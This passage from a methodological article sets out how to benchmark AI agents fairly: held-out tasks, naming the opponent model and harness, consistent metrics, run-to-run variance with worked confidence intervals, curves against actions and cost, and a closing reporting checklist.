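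A report should list such rules for both sides and, if possible, give results with some of them removed. It should also include results on tasks the developers didn't see while building their agents. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the practice tasks. An agent that only books flights should be tested on booking sites with changed layouts, while one that can supposedly do anything on the web should be tested on new kinds of tasks. Only five of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined had a suitable held-out set or planned one.

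An advantage can shrink on held-out data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) let coding agents improve a program using one year's data, and the gains were two thirds smaller on a later year's data.

### The opponent and the metric

A win over one language-model agent shows little about language models in general. The report should name the model, version, settings and harness, and explain why the model was a strong opponent at the time. The preview's main language-model entry used GPT-4.1 when stronger reasoning models already existed.

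A recent agent isn't always a strong one. When Xue and colleagues tested six web agents, only Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Changing the model can also reverse a ranking of harnesses, as it did for the coding agents in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. A result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness.

Researchers should choose the metric before they see the results, and report a second one if the two could disagree, as they did in the 2025 preview. They should also calculate the metric the same way for every method they compare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of two Atari agents, CURL and DER. CURL's reported score used its highest result during training, while DER's used its result at the end.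 CURL had the higher reported score, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher.

The benchmark's release number matters for the same reason. Newer releases of τ-bench changed some tasks without changing their identifiers, so two scores for the same task identifier may not be comparable.

It also helps to show how far a score is above the trivial baseline. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses a scale on which an uninformative answer gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

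```
adjusted score = (agent − trivial baseline) / (perfect score − trivial baseline)
```

If the 38% baseline on the τ-bench airline tasks is rescaled to zero, a score of 54% becomes (54 − 38) / (100 − 38), or 26%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports whether each run clearly beats the trivial score, and how much of the gap between a plain language model and a specialist model the agent closes.

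### How many runs are enough

Most agents behave partly at random, so their scores change from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, settings and harness ten times each on 500 coding tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time, didn't remove the differences. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be due to luck alone.

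A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

Suppose a search agent finishes 10, 12, 9, 11 and 8 levels in five runs, and a learned agent finishes 7, 9, 8, 11 and 5. The averages are 10 and 8. For the search agent, the calculation goes like this:

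```
standard deviation of the five results     1.58
divided by √5                              0.71
times 2.78 (the t value for five runs)     1.96
95% interval                               10 ± 1.96, or about 8.0 to 12.0
```

The learned agent's interval is 5.2 to 10.8, which overlaps the search agent's. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the agents differ, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference. Here the difference is 2 levels, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.9. The search agent is probably better, but these runs don't rule out that the learned agent is. With 20 runs each and the same spread, the interval would be about 0.8 to 3.2, which would be much stronger evidence for the search agent.

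This calculation assumes that the results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the bootstrap, which doesn't. A computer draws sets of runs at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the score for each set. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Neither method can make up for having very few runs, and bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried several kinds of 95% interval on ten runs of a learning agent, and four of the intervals did not contain the average of 250 runs.

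The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference and on the metric. Reinforcement learning papers commonly use three to ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five Atari agents 100 times each and estimated that a reliable median score across 26 games would take 50 to 100 runs. They recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because it needs fewer runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports that detecting the effect of a better model took about 21 runs of each version, and that distinguishing between coding agents using the same model took between 39 and 113.

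More runs don't help if the benchmark has too few tasks. A deterministic search agent gets the same result every time in a deterministic game, but it might do much better or worse on other games. The search-engine agent's 51% comes from a sample of 100 tasks, so the interval for the full benchmark is about 41% to 61%.

Researchers should also avoid reporting only the best of several attempts. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. A programmer who can check each answer may care about the 52.9%, while someone who needs reliable results should look at the 15.5%.

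### Scores at more than one budget

Even a precise score applies to only one budget. Here are invented results for a search agent and a language-model agent on the same 25 levels:

| Actions allowed | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels finished by search | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Levels finished by the language model | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

With 1,000 actions, the language model finishes twice as many levels as the search agent, but the search agent overtakes it somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 actions and finishes nearly twice as many levels by 100,000. The language model learns more from each action but soon stops making progress, while the search agent progresses slowly but keeps going.

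The comparison changes if the limit is money instead of actions. Suppose one cent buys one action by the language model or 1,000 actions by the search agent. For $1, the language model finishes 5 levels and the search agent finishes 16. Even with $10, the language model finishes only 8. The curves cross when we plot them against actions but not against money, so a report should show both plots.

These curves usually need no extra runs. If an agent ignores its budget, researchers can make one long run and record the action on which it finishes each level. An agent that plans around its budget needs a separate run for each limit. The hidden-curve heuristic from JafariRaviz and colleagues is one example, because it divides up its tries in advance.

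A flat curve doesn't prove that an agent has reached its limit. The graph-search agent was stuck for a long time on the sixth level of vc33, then finished the next two quickly.

### Objections to strong baselines

Strong baselines can take a lot of work to build. An expert program like AutoAscend has thousands of lines of code, and researchers with a new agent may not have the time or knowledge to write one. Simpler baselines take much less effort. A do-nothing agent makes no model calls, and the full set of tests that Chen and Chen propose for ALFWorld takes at most 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor. When a baseline is hard to build, it makes more sense for the benchmark's makers to build and publish it once than for every team to write its own. If even that is too much work, they can explain why they left the baseline out. *MultiVerse*, for example, explains that it has no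 human baseline because people would have had to do hundreds of long tasks by hand.

Another objection is that a tuned search can overfit, picking up details of the test tasks that don't apply elsewhere. A neural network can do this during training, and a search program can do it when its designer keeps adjusting the rules until the score goes up. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a simple lookup table could get 100% on many agent benchmarks. Designers should stop changing either the network or the search program before they run it on the held-out tasks.

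An overfitted baseline can still be informative if the conclusion is about the benchmark. The ALFWorld script shows that a trained agent can get a high score on ALFWorld while making little use of what it observes. It isn't evidence that scripts are better than trained agents at housework, because the script would probably do much worse in homes where objects are in unusual places.

### A reporting checklist

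- Give the scores of a do-nothing agent, a random agent and the strongest simple method available.
- List what each agent could observe, which tools it had, and whether it could save or restore the environment.
- State the limits on actions, time, computation and money, and include training.
- Describe the tuning on each side, including the number of settings and the tasks used to choose them.
- List the hand-written rules and any knowledge of the task that they contain.
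- Name the opponent's model, version, settings, harness and test date.
- Say which tasks the developers had seen, and give separate results for new ones.
- Name the benchmark release, define the metric, and say when you chose it.
- Publish the result of every run, with an interval for the difference between the agents.
- Plot scores against actions and against cost.
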